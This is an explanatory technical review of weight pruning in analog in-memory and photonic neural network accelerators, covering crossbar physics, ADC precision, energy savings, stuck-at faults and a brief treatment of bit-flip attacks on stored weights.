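# Weight pruning in analog neural network hardware: energy savings and security

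## Analog neural network hardware, pruning and faults

A neural network spends most of its computation multiplying vectors by matrices. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and passes the result to the next layer. A digital processor stores the weights in memory and fetches them whenever it computes a layer. Moving them can take more time and energy than the arithmetic (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*). An analog accelerator performs the multiplications and sums with physical quantities such as current or light intensity. Most designs do this inside the memory that holds the weights, so the weights don't have to move.

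Analog neural network hardware is usually used for inference, which means running a network that has already been trained. At scale, inference can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost of machine learning, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026). Designers often prune the network for further savings, setting some of its weights to zero and usually retraining it afterwards. In an analog accelerator, a zero weight is often still a physical component that carries current and can fail or be tampered with. Whether pruning makes the device more or less fragile depends largely on how the hardware stores its weights.

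### How a crossbar multiplies

The central part of most analog accelerators is the crossbar, a grid of memory cells with a wire along each row and column. Each cell connects its row wire to its column wire. The cell's conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance, represents a weight.

To multiply, the circuit applies a voltage to each row, in proportion to one input number. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage on its row times its conductance, which is one multiplication. All the cells of a column feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents that meet on a wire add up, which gives the sum. The current at the foot of column *j* is therefore

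I<sub>j</sub> = V<sub>1</sub>G<sub>1j</sub> + V<sub>2</sub>G<sub>2j</sub> + V<sub>3</sub>G<sub>3j</sub> + …

In a crossbar of two rows and two columns, the cells of the first column might have conductances of 50 and 10 microsiemens, and those of the second column 20 and 40. If the circuit puts 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second, the first column carries 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 11 microamperes, and the second 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 microamperes. Both sums appear at the same time. A crossbar of 128 rows and 128 columns, a common size in research, carries out 16,384 multiplications this way in one step.

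### Signed weights, finer weights and the digital parts

A conductance cannot be negative, but about half of a network's weights usually are. Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021), in *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators*, compare the two common ways to represent negative weights. The first uses two cells for each weight and subtracts one cell's current from the other's. In the version they evaluate, one cell of this differential pair stores the size of a positive weight and the other the size of a negative weight, so at least one cell is always at its lowest conductance, and both are when the weight is zero.

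The second remedy, offset subtraction, uses one set of cells and shifts every weight upwards before storing it. An 8-bit weight between −128 and 127 becomes a number between 0 and 255, and the circuit later subtracts the contribution of the added 128 from the result. A zero weight is therefore stored as 128, in the middle of the range, which matters a lot for pruning.

Resistive memory cells also have limited precision. Most reported cells offer fewer than 100 distinct conductance levels, and practical demonstrations typically reach about 4 bits, or 16 levels, according to the survey in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025). Designers who want finer weights can spread each one over several cells, a technique called bit slicing. The 6-bit number 58, for example, equals 8 × 7 + 2, so a cell in one column can store the 7 and a cell in another can store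 the 2. The hardware reads both columns, multiplies the first result by 8 (a three-place binary shift) and adds the second. Slicing requires extra cells and readings. In simulations of unpruned image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that it improved accuracy only slightly over storing the whole weight in one cell.

A good deal of ordinary digital circuitry surrounds the crossbar. de Lima, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs*, describe the sequence. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn the input numbers into voltages, often one bit at a time over several cycles. The cells multiply, and the column wires sum the results. Analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn each column's current into a number, and digital logic shifts and adds the numbers from different slices and crossbars. Several columns usually share one ADC because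 ADCs are large. ADCs can also use more energy than the analog computation itself.

Designs also differ in where they store the weights. Crossbars of non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, can hold all of a network's weights for as long as it runs. Designs based on SRAM, the fast memory found on ordinary processors, tend to reuse a few arrays and reload them with successive blocks of weights, as Karfakis and Gupta explain. Weights waiting to be loaded are stored as bits in conventional digital memory and reach the arrays over a conventional data path. Both the memory and the data path might be vulnerable to attack, so knowing that a design is analog is not enough to tell where its weights are exposed.

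### Cell types and photonic accelerators

The on/off ratio, a cell's highest conductance divided by its lowest, matters more for pruning than any other property of the cell. It varies widely between technologies. The typical ratios below come from *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (Neuner, Padberg and colleagues, 2025), a review of digital logic that covers the same devices.

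A resistive memory (RRAM or ReRAM) cell has an insulating layer between two metal electrodes. A voltage moves charged defects or metal ions through the layer until they form a thin conducting filament, and a voltage of the opposite sign breaks the filament. Cells that move oxygen vacancies have an on/off ratio of roughly 10, while cells that move metal ions often exceed 100 but keep their state less well. Resistive cells use less energy than phase-change cells but vary more between devices and between writes.

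Phase-change memory stores a value in the structure of a glassy material. A short, hot pulse melts a small region, which then cools too fast to form crystals and conducts poorly. A longer, milder pulse lets crystals grow, so the material conducts well. On/off ratios often exceed 100. IBM Research's *In-memory computing for deep learning inference* describes a physical 64-core analog chip with phase-change cells that classifies about as accurately as floating-point arithmetic.

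Each magnetic memory (MRAM) cell has two magnetic layers separated by a thin barrier. The cell conducts better when the layers point the same way than when they point opposite ways. It can be written quickly and withstands many writes, but its conductance is only 2 to 3 times as high in one state as in the other.

SRAM stores each bit as a voltage in a small transistor circuit and loses it when the power goes off. Each cell holds one bit, so a multi-bit weight needs several cells. The analog part of such a design is the summing, which uses currents, electric charges or the timing of pulses.

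Photonic accelerators compute with light. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examines a design that fetches weights from an electrical memory, converts them to voltages and uses these to set the strength of the light signals that carry out the multiplication. The analog part of this design has no cells that store weights. A pruned weight is a zero in digital memory, which an attacker can target to change weights. Other optical designs store weights in a material. *Progress and challenges of phase change memory for in-memory computing*, a review by Su, Guo and colleagues, covers one such approach, phase-change memory, for both optical and electrical computing. Results therefore carry over only partly between crossbars and photonic hardware.

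### Pruning, and what remains of a pruned weight

The simplest way to choose which weights to remove is magnitude pruning. Engineers train the network, set the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero and retrain the rest to recover lost accuracy. They often repeat this cycle. *ReaLPrune* (Joardar, Doppa and colleagues, 2021) removed a quarter of the remaining weights in each round. At that rate, about a tenth of the weights are left after eight rounds. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, and the surviving weights are those that stay non-zero.

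Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the matrix, while structured pruning removes whole groups, such as a row or column of the matrix, or a filter or channel of an image network (each of which corresponds to certain rows or columns). The table shows both methods applied to the same matrix, which has one row for each input and one column for each output. Both remove eight of the sixteen weights, giving a sparsity of 50%.

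| Input | Original weights | Unstructured pruning | Structured pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, –, 0.4, – |
| 2 | −0.3, 0.6, −0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0.6, −0.8, 0 | −0.3, –, −0.8, – |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.7, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.7, –, 0.5, – |
| 4 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.6, 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.6, –, 0.2, – |

Unstructured pruning removes the eight smallest weights. Structured pruning removes the second and fourth columns, whose weights have the smallest totals, so it discards a 0.6 and a 0.5 that unstructured pruning keeps. Because unstructured pruning can remove any weight, it generally reaches a higher sparsity for the same loss of accuracy. *Pruning for Improved ADC Efficiency in Crossbar-based Analog In-memory Accelerators* (Ibrayev, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off.

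The advantage shrinks on a crossbar. In the example, every row and column still contains a surviving weight after unstructured pruning. An input voltage reaches every cell in its row, and an output collects current from every cell in its column, so the hardware cannot switch off individual cells. A designer also cannot simply pack the surviving weights together, because a weight moved to another column would be added to the wrong sum. In an extreme case given by Joardar and colleagues, a crossbar with 128 rows and 128 columns could hold only 128 surviving weights, a sparsity of 99.2%, and still have one in every row and column. The designer could then not free any row or column.

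A pruned cell is a physical cell that remains in the crossbar and stores a pruned weight at the lowest conductance, which is rarely zero. *Mitigate Parasitic Resistance in Resistive Crossbar-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) simulates a crossbar whose cells have a resistance of 15 kilohms when fully on and 300 kilohms when fully off, an on/off ratio of 20. At 0.2 volts, a cell passes 13.3 microamperes when fully on and 0.67 microamperes when fully off. A column of 128 pruned cells, all driven at 0.2 volts, would therefore carry about 85 microamperes, more than the current through six fully on cells. With the on/off ratios typical of magnetic memory, a pruned cell would pass between a third and a half of the maximum current.

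Differential pairs can keep these leftover currents from distorting the result, because both cells of a pruned pair pass the same small current and the subtraction cancels it. How well it cancels depends on how closely the two cells match, and both currents use power whether or not they cancel.

Offset subtraction, however, stores a zero weight as 128, or 10000000 in binary. If each cell holds two bits, the cell with the leading bits stores binary 10, two-thirds of the way up its range. If one cell holds the whole weight, pruning sets that cell to about half of its maximum conductance, so pruning a negative weight raises the conductance. Claims that pruned cells draw little current, or that they sit safely at one end of the range, are true for differential pairs but not for offset subtraction.

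Trained networks also have many weights close to zero before pruning. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the average conductance for an unpruned 8-bit image classifier, stored in differential pairs with an ideal lowest conductance of zero, was 1.95% of the maximum. With offset subtraction, the average was close to 50%. Pruning a network stored in differential pairs therefore moves many cells only from nearly off to fully off, so it may save less cell current than the sparsity suggests.

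Structured pruning can remove cells altogether. In the example, the second and fourth columns no longer produce any output, so the hardware can switch them off, use them for other weights or omit them. The next layer's rows for those two outputs then receive no input, so designers can delete them too. *Examining and Mitigating the Impact of Crossbar Non-idealities* (Bhattacharjee, Bhatnagar and Panda, 2022) does this before mapping a network onto simulated crossbars. Removed cells draw no current and cannot fail. However, the remaining crossbars are dense with surviving weights, whereas unstructured pruning leaves the surviving weights scattered among pruned cells. Faults can therefore affect two networks with the same sparsity quite differently.

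Structured sparsity can also leave cells unused. de Lima and colleagues describe a straightforward way of placing a block-structured language model on 256-by-256 crossbars, in blocks of 32. The blocks fill only 12.5% of the cells, and zeros fill the rest. They used the empty space with a denser packing scheme, which they tested in simulation.

### Non-idealities, drift and faults

A real crossbar does not compute exactly the sums above. A non-ideality is any departure of a real analog circuit from exact arithmetic. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, collect the sources of error in one expression for the output currents:

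i = (G + δG)(v + δv) + δi

Here G is the table of intended conductances and v is the list of intended voltages. δG covers errors in the conductances, δv covers errors in the voltages that the DACs supply, and δi covers errors in the readout and the ADCs. If the 50-microsiemens cell in the first example ends up at 52, its column carries 11.4 microamperes instead of the correct 11.

Some of these errors stay fixed. Programming leaves a cell slightly off target, and wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches distant cells, an effect that grows faster than the size of the crossbar. Other errors change with time. Readings of the same cell fluctuate, and its conductance can slowly change after programming, even with no voltage on the cell. This slow change, called drift, is well known in phase-change memory, where Mannocci and colleagues reproduce measurements from real devices.

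The combined effect of ordinary non-idealities can be severe. Karfakis and Gupta simulated an unpruned image classifier on resistive crossbars with 6-bit ADCs. One day after programming, its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4% without any fault or attack. Transforming the weights mathematically before storing them restored accuracy to up to 82.9%. Such errors may cause part of the harm seen in simulations of an attack or a pruning method, so a fair test needs a comparison with an unpruned network on the same imperfect hardware.

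A stuck-at fault is a more severe error. *PRUNIX* (2022), a study of pruning for crossbars, defines it as a cell fixed at a low conductance (stuck-off) or a high one (stuck-on), so that it no longer responds to programming. Some cells are stuck when manufactured, and others become stuck after repeated writing. In the first example, suppose that the cells range from 3.3 to 67 microsiemens. If the 10-microsiemens cell sticks on, its column carries 16.7 microamperes instead of 11. If the 50-microsiemens cell sticks off, the column carries only about 1.7. The size of the error depends on the cell's intended conductance and on whether it sticks on or off.

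Simulation results depend on the assumed proportions of stuck-off and stuck-on faults. *STAR* (2026), a study of self-repair in memristive hardware, makes the two equally likely by default but also tests uneven mixtures, because the true proportions depend on the physics of the device. It notes that earlier work on the same kind of repair dealt mainly with stuck-off faults. The distinction matters for pruning because a stuck-off fault in a pruned cell leaves the weight at zero, as intended, while a stuck-on fault turns it into a large weight.

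These definitions apply whatever the cause of the fault. A cell stuck because of a manufacturing defect changes the column current by the same amount as one stuck because somebody damaged it. Accidental faults fall on cells regardless of how much the network depends on them, and engineers can describe them by a rate and an average effect. An attacker who can target specific cells will instead pick the few weights that matter most. Fault injection means causing hardware errors on purpose, in a simulation or on a device. A simulation that injects faults at random models accidents, even if its title includes the word "attack".

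A network that tolerates many random faults may still fail after a handful of bit flips chosen by an attacker. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes selected bits of the stored weights to damage or steer the network. Lu and colleagues point out that such a change has a definite direction and is often large, unlike random noise around the correct value. For example, flipping the leading bit of a 4-bit weight changes −3 to 5, a jump of half the available range. The attack they simulate uses the network's gradients, which measure how much each weight affects the error, to find the most damaging bits one after another. Targeting bits this precisely requires considerable knowledge and access, and an attacker may have neither.

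Pruning a network for an analog accelerator raises three questions. How much energy does pruning save when the converters and the pruned cells that stay in place are counted? Does it make accidental faults and deliberate attacks more harmful or less harmful, or does it have no effect? Which attackers could realistically threaten such a device, given the knowledge and access they would need?

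## How much energy pruning saves

Pruning three-quarters of a network's weights rarely cuts an analog accelerator's energy use by three-quarters. A crossbar multiplies by all its weights at once, including the zeros, and the surrounding circuits do much the same work whatever the weights are. Pruning can still save energy by lowering the current through the cells, freeing whole crossbars, or allowing less precise ADCs. The savings vary widely, and nearly all the figures come from calculation or simulation.

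### Where the energy goes

ADCs tend to use more energy than any other component. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, report that ADCs use up to 60% of total energy in recent analog chips. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, use a model based partly on a measured chip and find that ADCs dominate the energy use of the crossbar and its immediate circuits.

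Some higher estimates of the ADCs' share of energy are based on older designs. Ibrayev and colleagues attribute up to 80% of total energy to the ADCs, citing ISAAC, a resistive-memory accelerator design from 2016. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites the same design but says that all the circuits around the crossbars use roughly half of the energy, with the ADCs using the largest part of that half. The lower figure fits the recent chips better, so an ADC share of 60% is a generous assumption for the calculations below.

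Each component's share of the total energy limits what pruning can save. If ADCs use 60% of the energy and pruning halves their consumption, the total falls by 30%. Memory and communication may use as much energy as before. In the *SMART-AIMC* model, changing ADC precision affects neither.

A conventional ADC converts every input at full resolution, even when only one row of the crossbar is active (*ReCross*, 2025), so having some zeros in a column doesn't save ADC energy. The hardware can skip the conversion only if all of a crossbar's weights or all of its inputs are zero. Even when most inputs are zero, the nonzero ones are usually scattered among them, so nearly every crossbar receives at least one and has to run in full (Dang, He and Li, *VARA*, 2026). Scattered zero weights waste power in the same way, according to *Sensitivity-Aware Mixed-Precision Quantization for ReRAM-based Computing-in-Memory*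 (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025).

### Lower cell currents

A cell with voltage V and conductance G passes a current of VG, so it uses a power of V × VG, or V²G. All the cells in a row share the same voltage. The power of the whole array is therefore the sum, over the rows, of the voltage squared times the row's total conductance:

P = V<sub>1</sub>²(G<sub>11</sub> + G<sub>12</sub> + …) + V<sub>2</sub>²(G<sub>21</sub> + G<sub>22</sub> + …) + …

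In the two-by-two crossbar of the previous section, the first row had a voltage of 0.2 volts and conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens. The second row had 0.1 volts and conductances of 10 and 40. The array uses 0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.3 microwatts. If a pruned cell keeps a conductance of 3.3 microsiemens, pruning the 20-microsiemens weight saves about 0.67 microwatts, a fifth of the total, while pruning the 10-microsiemens weight saves only 0.07 microwatts, or 2%. Magnitude pruning would choose the 10-microsiemens weight because it is smaller. In differential pairs, the smallest weights also use the least power.

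The on/off ratio also limits the savings. Suppose every cell in an array is fully on, and a designer prunes 75% of them in a technology with an on/off ratio of 20. The remaining cells use 25% of the original power, and the pruned cells use another 0.75 × 1/20, or 3.75%. The array's power therefore falls to about 29% of the original, rather than 25%.

Even this example overstates the savings from pruning, because few cells in a trained network are fully on. Xiao and colleagues reported an average conductance of 1.95% of the maximum for an unpruned image classifier in differential pairs, assuming a lowest conductance of zero. With an on/off ratio of 20, the lowest setting is 5% of the maximum, which raises the average to about 6.9%. If a designer pruned every weight but left the cells in place, the average would fall only to 5%, so pruning could save at most 27% of this array's power.

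The table repeats both calculations for other on/off ratios. It gives the remaining power as a share of the original, assuming equally strong inputs on all rows.

| On/off ratio | All cells fully on, then 75% pruned | Typical image classifier, all weights pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (magnetic memory) | 55% | 97% |
| 10 (resistive memory that moves oxygen vacancies) | 33% | 85% |
| 20 (the example above) | 29% | 73% |
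| 100 (phase-change memory) | 26% | 34% |

The last column is a lower limit that no working network could reach. Pruning saves even less with offset subtraction, where the average conductance stays close to 50% of the maximum.

SRAM designs can avoid this leftover current. In *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a 65-nanometre circuit that stores each weight as −1, 0 or 1 in a pair of SRAM cells. For a zero, both cells hold a low voltage, so the transistors they control stay off and no current leaves the column wires, whatever the input. The current drawn through the cells therefore falls in proportion to sparsity. But the converter still compares all 127 columns with a shared reference voltage that rises step by step, so zero weights don't reduce its work.

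Lower column currents might also save energy in the ADC. Dang and colleagues model the ADC's dynamic power as proportional to the square of the column current, because the current sets the voltage to which the converter charges its sampling capacitor. By that formula, reducing a column's current to 29% of its original value would reduce the dynamic power to about 8%. This saving is uncertain because other ADC models depend on the resolution or the number of comparison steps, and not on the size of the input.

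Zero inputs reduce current more than zero weights do. A row at zero volts draws no power, even through cells that are fully on, whereas a pruned resistive cell still draws current whenever its row is active. The array's power also depends on the values of its weights, which an attacker who can measure the power may be able to exploit.

### Fewer crossbars

Structured pruning can save more energy because it can remove whole crossbars, along with their cell current, input drivers and ADC conversions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how many 32×32 crossbars pruning saves in VGG11 and VGG16, image classifiers with 11 and 16 layers. They set the sparsity of each layer to 80% and trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

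Removing channels and filters cut the number of crossbars by a factor of 19.69 for VGG11 and 19.60 for VGG16. The other two methods remove smaller pieces, each the length of one crossbar column or one crossbar row. Removing column-length pieces cut the number by factors of 4.26 and 5.57, and removing row-length pieces cut it by factors of 4.88 and 4.89. In ordinary software, the pruned networks' accuracy was within about 2.4 percentage points of the unpruned networks', but simulated crossbar imperfections often reduced accuracy more in the pruned networks.

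Arithmetic probably explains the gap between a factor of 20 and a factor of 5. Removing 80% of each layer's filters leaves a fifth of its columns and a fifth of the next layer's rows, so each matrix in the middle of the network shrinks to one twenty-fifth of its size. Removing 80% of the smaller pieces leaves a fifth of the matrix. The results for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, fit the same pattern. A setting of 60% should leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of a matrix, a reduction of 6.25 times, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained 5.64 times for VGG11 and 4.20 times for VGG16. An "80% sparse" network can therefore have lost 80% or about 95% of its weights, depending on what the percentage refers to.

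These figures count crossbars, which measures chip area better than energy. An image network slides each filter across the image, reusing the same crossbar at every position. In the usual version of VGG11 for CIFAR-10, the first layer applies its filters at 1,024 positions and the last convolutional layers at only 4. Removing a crossbar from the first layer would therefore save 256 times as many multiplications and conversions as removing one from the last convolutional layers. Because the later layers hold most of the weights and fill most crossbars, pruning can remove a large share of the crossbars but save a much smaller share of the energy.

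### Lower ADC precision

An ADC with M bits distinguishes 2<sup>M</sup> levels. A column of 64 cells that each add either zero or one unit of current can sum to 64, which needs about six bits. If half of the weights are zero, the sum can't exceed 32, so the leading bit carries almost no information and a five-bit converter is enough. The spacing between levels stays the same, so the remaining sums lose no accuracy.

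Ibrayev and colleagues give the general rule that a column needs a sparsity of 1 − 2<sup>−x</sup> to save x bits, which is 50% for one bit, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. Since the columns of a crossbar usually share an ADC, the column with the fewest zeros determines the saving. A crossbar whose least sparse column is 74% zeros needs the same converter as one at 50%. Extra zeros in the other columns save nothing and may reduce accuracy.

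Pruned cells still pass a small current, which complicates the rule. In a column of 64 cells with 75% sparsity and an on/off ratio of 20, the 16 surviving weights can contribute up to 16 units. The 48 pruned cells can add up to 2.4 more, which can push the sum past the range of a four-bit converter. Differential pairs avoid this problem if the circuit subtracts the two currents before conversion. The rule fails with offset subtraction because a zero weight adds a large current to the column.

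Ibrayev and colleagues designed a training method around the rule. It pushes all weights towards zero and penalizes differences in the number of non-zero weights between the columns of a crossbar. The penalty acts only on columns that have more non-zero weights than average, so sparser columns can keep theirs. After training, the method prunes all columns of each crossbar to the same useful level and retrains the network. In their example, the least sparse of 64 columns has 45 zeros out of 64, or 70%. The method rounds this up to 75% and prunes every column to 48 zeros. Another column, which ordinary pruning would have left with 9 weights, keeps 16.

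They tested the method in simulation on VGG11 with CIFAR-10 and on ResNet18, an 18-layer network, with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the results for crossbars of 64 rows and 64 columns. Before pruning, VGG11 had an accuracy of 90.87% and ResNet18 had an accuracy of 69.76%.

| Network | Pruning method | Sparsity | Accuracy | Reduction in ADC energy |
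|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | Individual weights | 95.65% | 90.26% | 2.60 times |
| VGG11 | Crossbar columns | 95.65% | 90.28% | 2.43 times |
| VGG11 | Crossbar rows | 95.65% | 90.71% | 3.10 times |
| VGG11 | Whole crossbars | 95.65% | 90.63% | 3.53 times |
| VGG11 | ADC-aware method | 90.19% | 90.30% | 4.00 times |
| ResNet18 | Individual weights | 72.74% | 69.16% | 1.10 times |
| ResNet18 | Whole crossbars | 72.74% | 68.54% | 1.07 times |
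| ResNet18 | ADC-aware method | 56.85% | 68.90% | 1.27 times |

Ordinary unstructured pruning left VGG11 with only one weight in 23, but its ADC energy fell by a factor of only 2.6. Column pruning did worst because the remaining columns were still dense, and even one dense column requires a precise ADC. The ADC-aware method saved more energy while setting fewer weights to zero. On ResNet18, however, every method saved little. Ibrayev and colleagues suggest that ResNets are generally harder to prune.

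The highest figure, a reduction of 7.13 times for VGG11, comes from smaller crossbars with 32 rows and 32 columns. Removing whole crossbars first raised it to 8.5 times. But small crossbars need more conversions to begin with. An output that adds up 64 products takes one six-bit conversion on a 64-row crossbar and two five-bit conversions on 32-row crossbars. If energy is proportional to the number of bits, the smaller crossbars use 10 units before pruning and the larger ones use 6. After pruning, they use about 1.4 and 1.5 units, which is almost the same, even though the reduction for the smaller crossbars is nearly twice as large.

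The effect on the whole accelerator is even smaller. If ADCs use 60% of the energy and nothing else changes, cutting ADC energy by a factor of 7.13 lowers the total by 52%, and cutting it by a factor of 1.27 lowers the total by 13%. Lower cell currents and removed crossbars could add to these savings. However, Ibrayev and colleagues' energy measure counts each crossbar once, no matter how often the network uses it. The figure for VGG11 therefore depends mostly on the later layers, which run least often.

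Their results also assume that ADC energy is proportional to the number of bits. How realistic this is depends on the converter. A successive-approximation ADC, a common choice for crossbars, makes one comparison per bit, but part of its energy use is fixed. *SimSkip* (2026) cites a design by Jo and colleagues in which skipping three of six comparisons reduced ADC power by only 31.5%. From this it estimates that about 37% of the energy of a conversion doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. Going from six bits to four would then save about 21%, compared with 33% under the proportional assumption. This estimate applies to a converter that stops early, and one built for four bits might save more.

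Flash ADCs, which compare the input with all levels at once, need 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 comparators. Going from six bits to four reduces the number from 63 to 15, so pruning could save much more with this type. At high precision, electrical noise becomes the limit for any converter, and Kavishwar and Shanbhag put the cost of each further bit at four times the energy. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) combines both effects in one formula:

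E = (k<sub>1</sub>B + k<sub>2</sub>4<sup>B</sup>)V<sub>DD</sub>²

Here B is the effective number of bits, V<sub>DD</sub> is the supply voltage, and k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are constants that fit the formula to published converters. The first term matters most at low precision and the second at high precision. Ibrayev and colleagues' crossbars need five to eight bits, and in that range a proportional rule is a reasonable approximation apart from the fixed energy. The same sparsity could save far more in accelerators that need 12 bits.

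### Photonic accelerators

Photonic accelerators have no column currents, so the savings depend on the component that sets each weight. Some designs use small heaters to change how light passes through a waveguide, and the heaters draw power as long as the weight is held. If a zero weight lets the designer turn a heater off, the saving lasts for the whole computation.

However, a zero weight doesn't always correspond to an idle heater. Coherent photonic networks combine light waves in a mesh of interferometers, devices that split and recombine light. Each weight depends on the settings of many interferometers, and a zero may require several heaters to stay on so that the waves cancel. Pruning the weights in software can therefore leave the heating power almost unchanged, so a designer has to prune the heater settings themselves. In designs that fetch weights from electrical memory, such as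 the one Lu and colleagues examined, a zero might save some of the energy for driving a modulator. Phase-change materials hold weights without power, so a zero saves no storage energy. In all of these designs, the laser and light detectors usually keep running.

*Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025) presents ARCHYTAS, a project funded by the European Defence Fund that plans to use pruning on digital, analog and photonic accelerators. The paper proposes building pruning and lower precision into the optical signals but gives no energy figures. The energy reductions calculated for crossbars do not apply to photonic hardware, because they depend on ADC sharing and cell conductances.

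### Language models

Language models have much larger weight matrices than the image classifiers above. De Lima and colleagues simulated three of them (BERT-large, BART-large and GPT-2-Medium) on an accelerator with phase-change memory. They replaced each large matrix with the product of two matrices whose non-zero weights lie in blocks along the diagonal. This produces structured sparsity similar to that from pruning, but it isn't strictly pruning because it calculates new weights.

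On BERT-large, the change reduced the number of weights by a factor of 8 and the arithmetic by a factor of 5.7. Energy fell much less. Averaged over the three models, it fell by a factor of 1.61 with a straightforward placement of the blocks and 1.74 with the denser packing scheme, which needed 87% fewer crossbars than the original models. De Lima and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to less precise ADCs, which needed 8 bits for the original models, 5 for the straightforward placement and 3 for the dense packing. They evaluated only memory use, delay and energy, and relied on earlier work on this kind of matrix for accuracy.

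The paper's breakdown of energy use by component suggests why an eightfold reduction in weights saves less than half of the energy. One multiplication on a crossbar of 256 rows and 256 columns uses 10 nanojoules, while communication uses 51.7. Sparsity reduces the energy for multiplication much more readily than the energy for communication. The blocks in a densely packed crossbar also have to run one at a time, because each column holds weights from several matrices. The hardware therefore uses fewer crossbars but runs each of them more often.

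Large models may still gain more from sparsity in the ADCs, because their converters need high precision. *SMART-AIMC* simulates unpruned language models on crossbars with 512 rows, using 12-bit conversion for the most sensitive outputs and 9-bit conversion for the rest. LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 7.01 with this setup (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). When the less sensitive outputs had only 8 bits, perplexity rose to about 310, making the model useless. By Ibrayev and colleagues' rule, 50% sparsity in every column would make an 8-bit converter as accurate as a 9-bit one. This would help only if the language model still worked well with half its weights removed in this balanced pattern, which neither study tested.

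### Measurements on fabricated chips

All the savings described so far come from calculations and simulations. Chip designers usually report efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. One TOPS/W equals one operation per picojoule. Such a figure describes a whole chip or circuit under particular conditions and doesn't show how much of the efficiency comes from sparsity.

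Ibrayev and colleagues cite two chip designs from 2021 that use sparsity. One is a 65-nanometre accelerator with analog memory, which its designers describe as having "adaptive analog sparsity" and a system efficiency of 44 TOPS/W. The other is an SRAM design with "dynamic" sparsity and adjustable precision, whose efficiency ranges from 35.5 to 127.2 TOPS/W. Sparsity doesn't account for all of that 3.6-fold range, because lower precision also saves energy. "Dynamic" sparsity usually refers to zeros among the inputs, which change with every image or sentence, not to pruned weights.

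To measure how much energy pruning saves, engineers would have to run the same network with and without pruning on one chip, at the same precision and with similar accuracy. They would also have to count only the operations the chip carries out. Some designers count skipped multiplications as completed ones, which makes the calculated efficiency rise with sparsity even if the chip's power stays the same.

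Measurements support a large energy advantage for analog hardware itself. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) compares an analog accelerator that reaches 128 TOPS/W with digital multiplication circuits at 5 TOPS/W, both in 28-nanometre technology and at the same supply voltage. The advantage shrinks when the comparison includes the rest of the system, such as memory and communication. With these included, the modelled advantage in *SMART-AIMC* is between 7 and 10 times for a language model's main multiplications. Savings from pruning would also shrink if they came only from the crossbars and ADCs.

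### Saving ADC energy without pruning

The sparsity rule's baseline is a converter that can handle the largest possible sum, but actual sums seldom come close to it. If the products in a column vary independently, the typical variation in their sum grows with the square root of the number of rows, while the largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows. Going from 128 to 512 rows doubles the typical variation but quadruples the range, so most of the converter's levels go unused.

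Kavishwar and Shanbhag exploit this without pruning. Their algorithm places the ADC's limits and levels where the sums are most likely to fall. In a model of a 28-nanometre SRAM circuit that adds 256 one-bit products, the ADC needed three fewer bits than with earlier methods, and the result was more accurate. A designer would have to prune 87.5% of the weights in every column to save three bits by the sparsity rule. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods start from different converters, but it shows that designers may be able to get part of the saving attributed to pruning by choosing a better ADC range.

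Clipping also addresses this unused range by capping the largest weights and inputs, so that the remaining values use more of the converter's range. In simulations of language models with 9-bit ADCs, *IMC-CLINIC* raised average accuracy by 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points over an existing method of choosing the caps. Clipping doesn't reduce ADC energy directly, but it can make a converter that uses less energy acceptable.

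Mixed precision saves energy by using more bits only where accuracy requires them. *SMART-AIMC* used 12 bits for 80% of the conversions in LLaMA-2-7B and reached a perplexity of 5.57, close to a digital processor's 5.47, at a modelled efficiency of 16.93 TOPS/W. Using fewer 12-bit conversions raised the efficiency to 22.82 TOPS/W but also raised the perplexity to 7.01. Chen, Tsai and colleagues instead vary the precision of the weights, storing important groups with 8 bits and the others with 4. In simulation, this reduced power by 40% for an image classifier compressed by 70%, which had an accuracy of 86.33%.

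Other designs skip work while the network runs. *SimSkip* reduces the number of comparisons within each conversion and saves an estimated 27% of ADC energy, after subtracting the energy its detection circuit uses. *CADC* (2025) makes more of the crossbars' partial sums zero and compresses the sums, which cut the energy for storing and moving them by 29.3% in simulation. Dang and colleagues keep the number of weights the same but train the network to produce more zero inputs, then regroup the inputs that tend to be zero at the same time so that the hardware can skip whole crossbars. They report that this cuts the entire system's energy use by 60% on average, with a small loss of accuracy.

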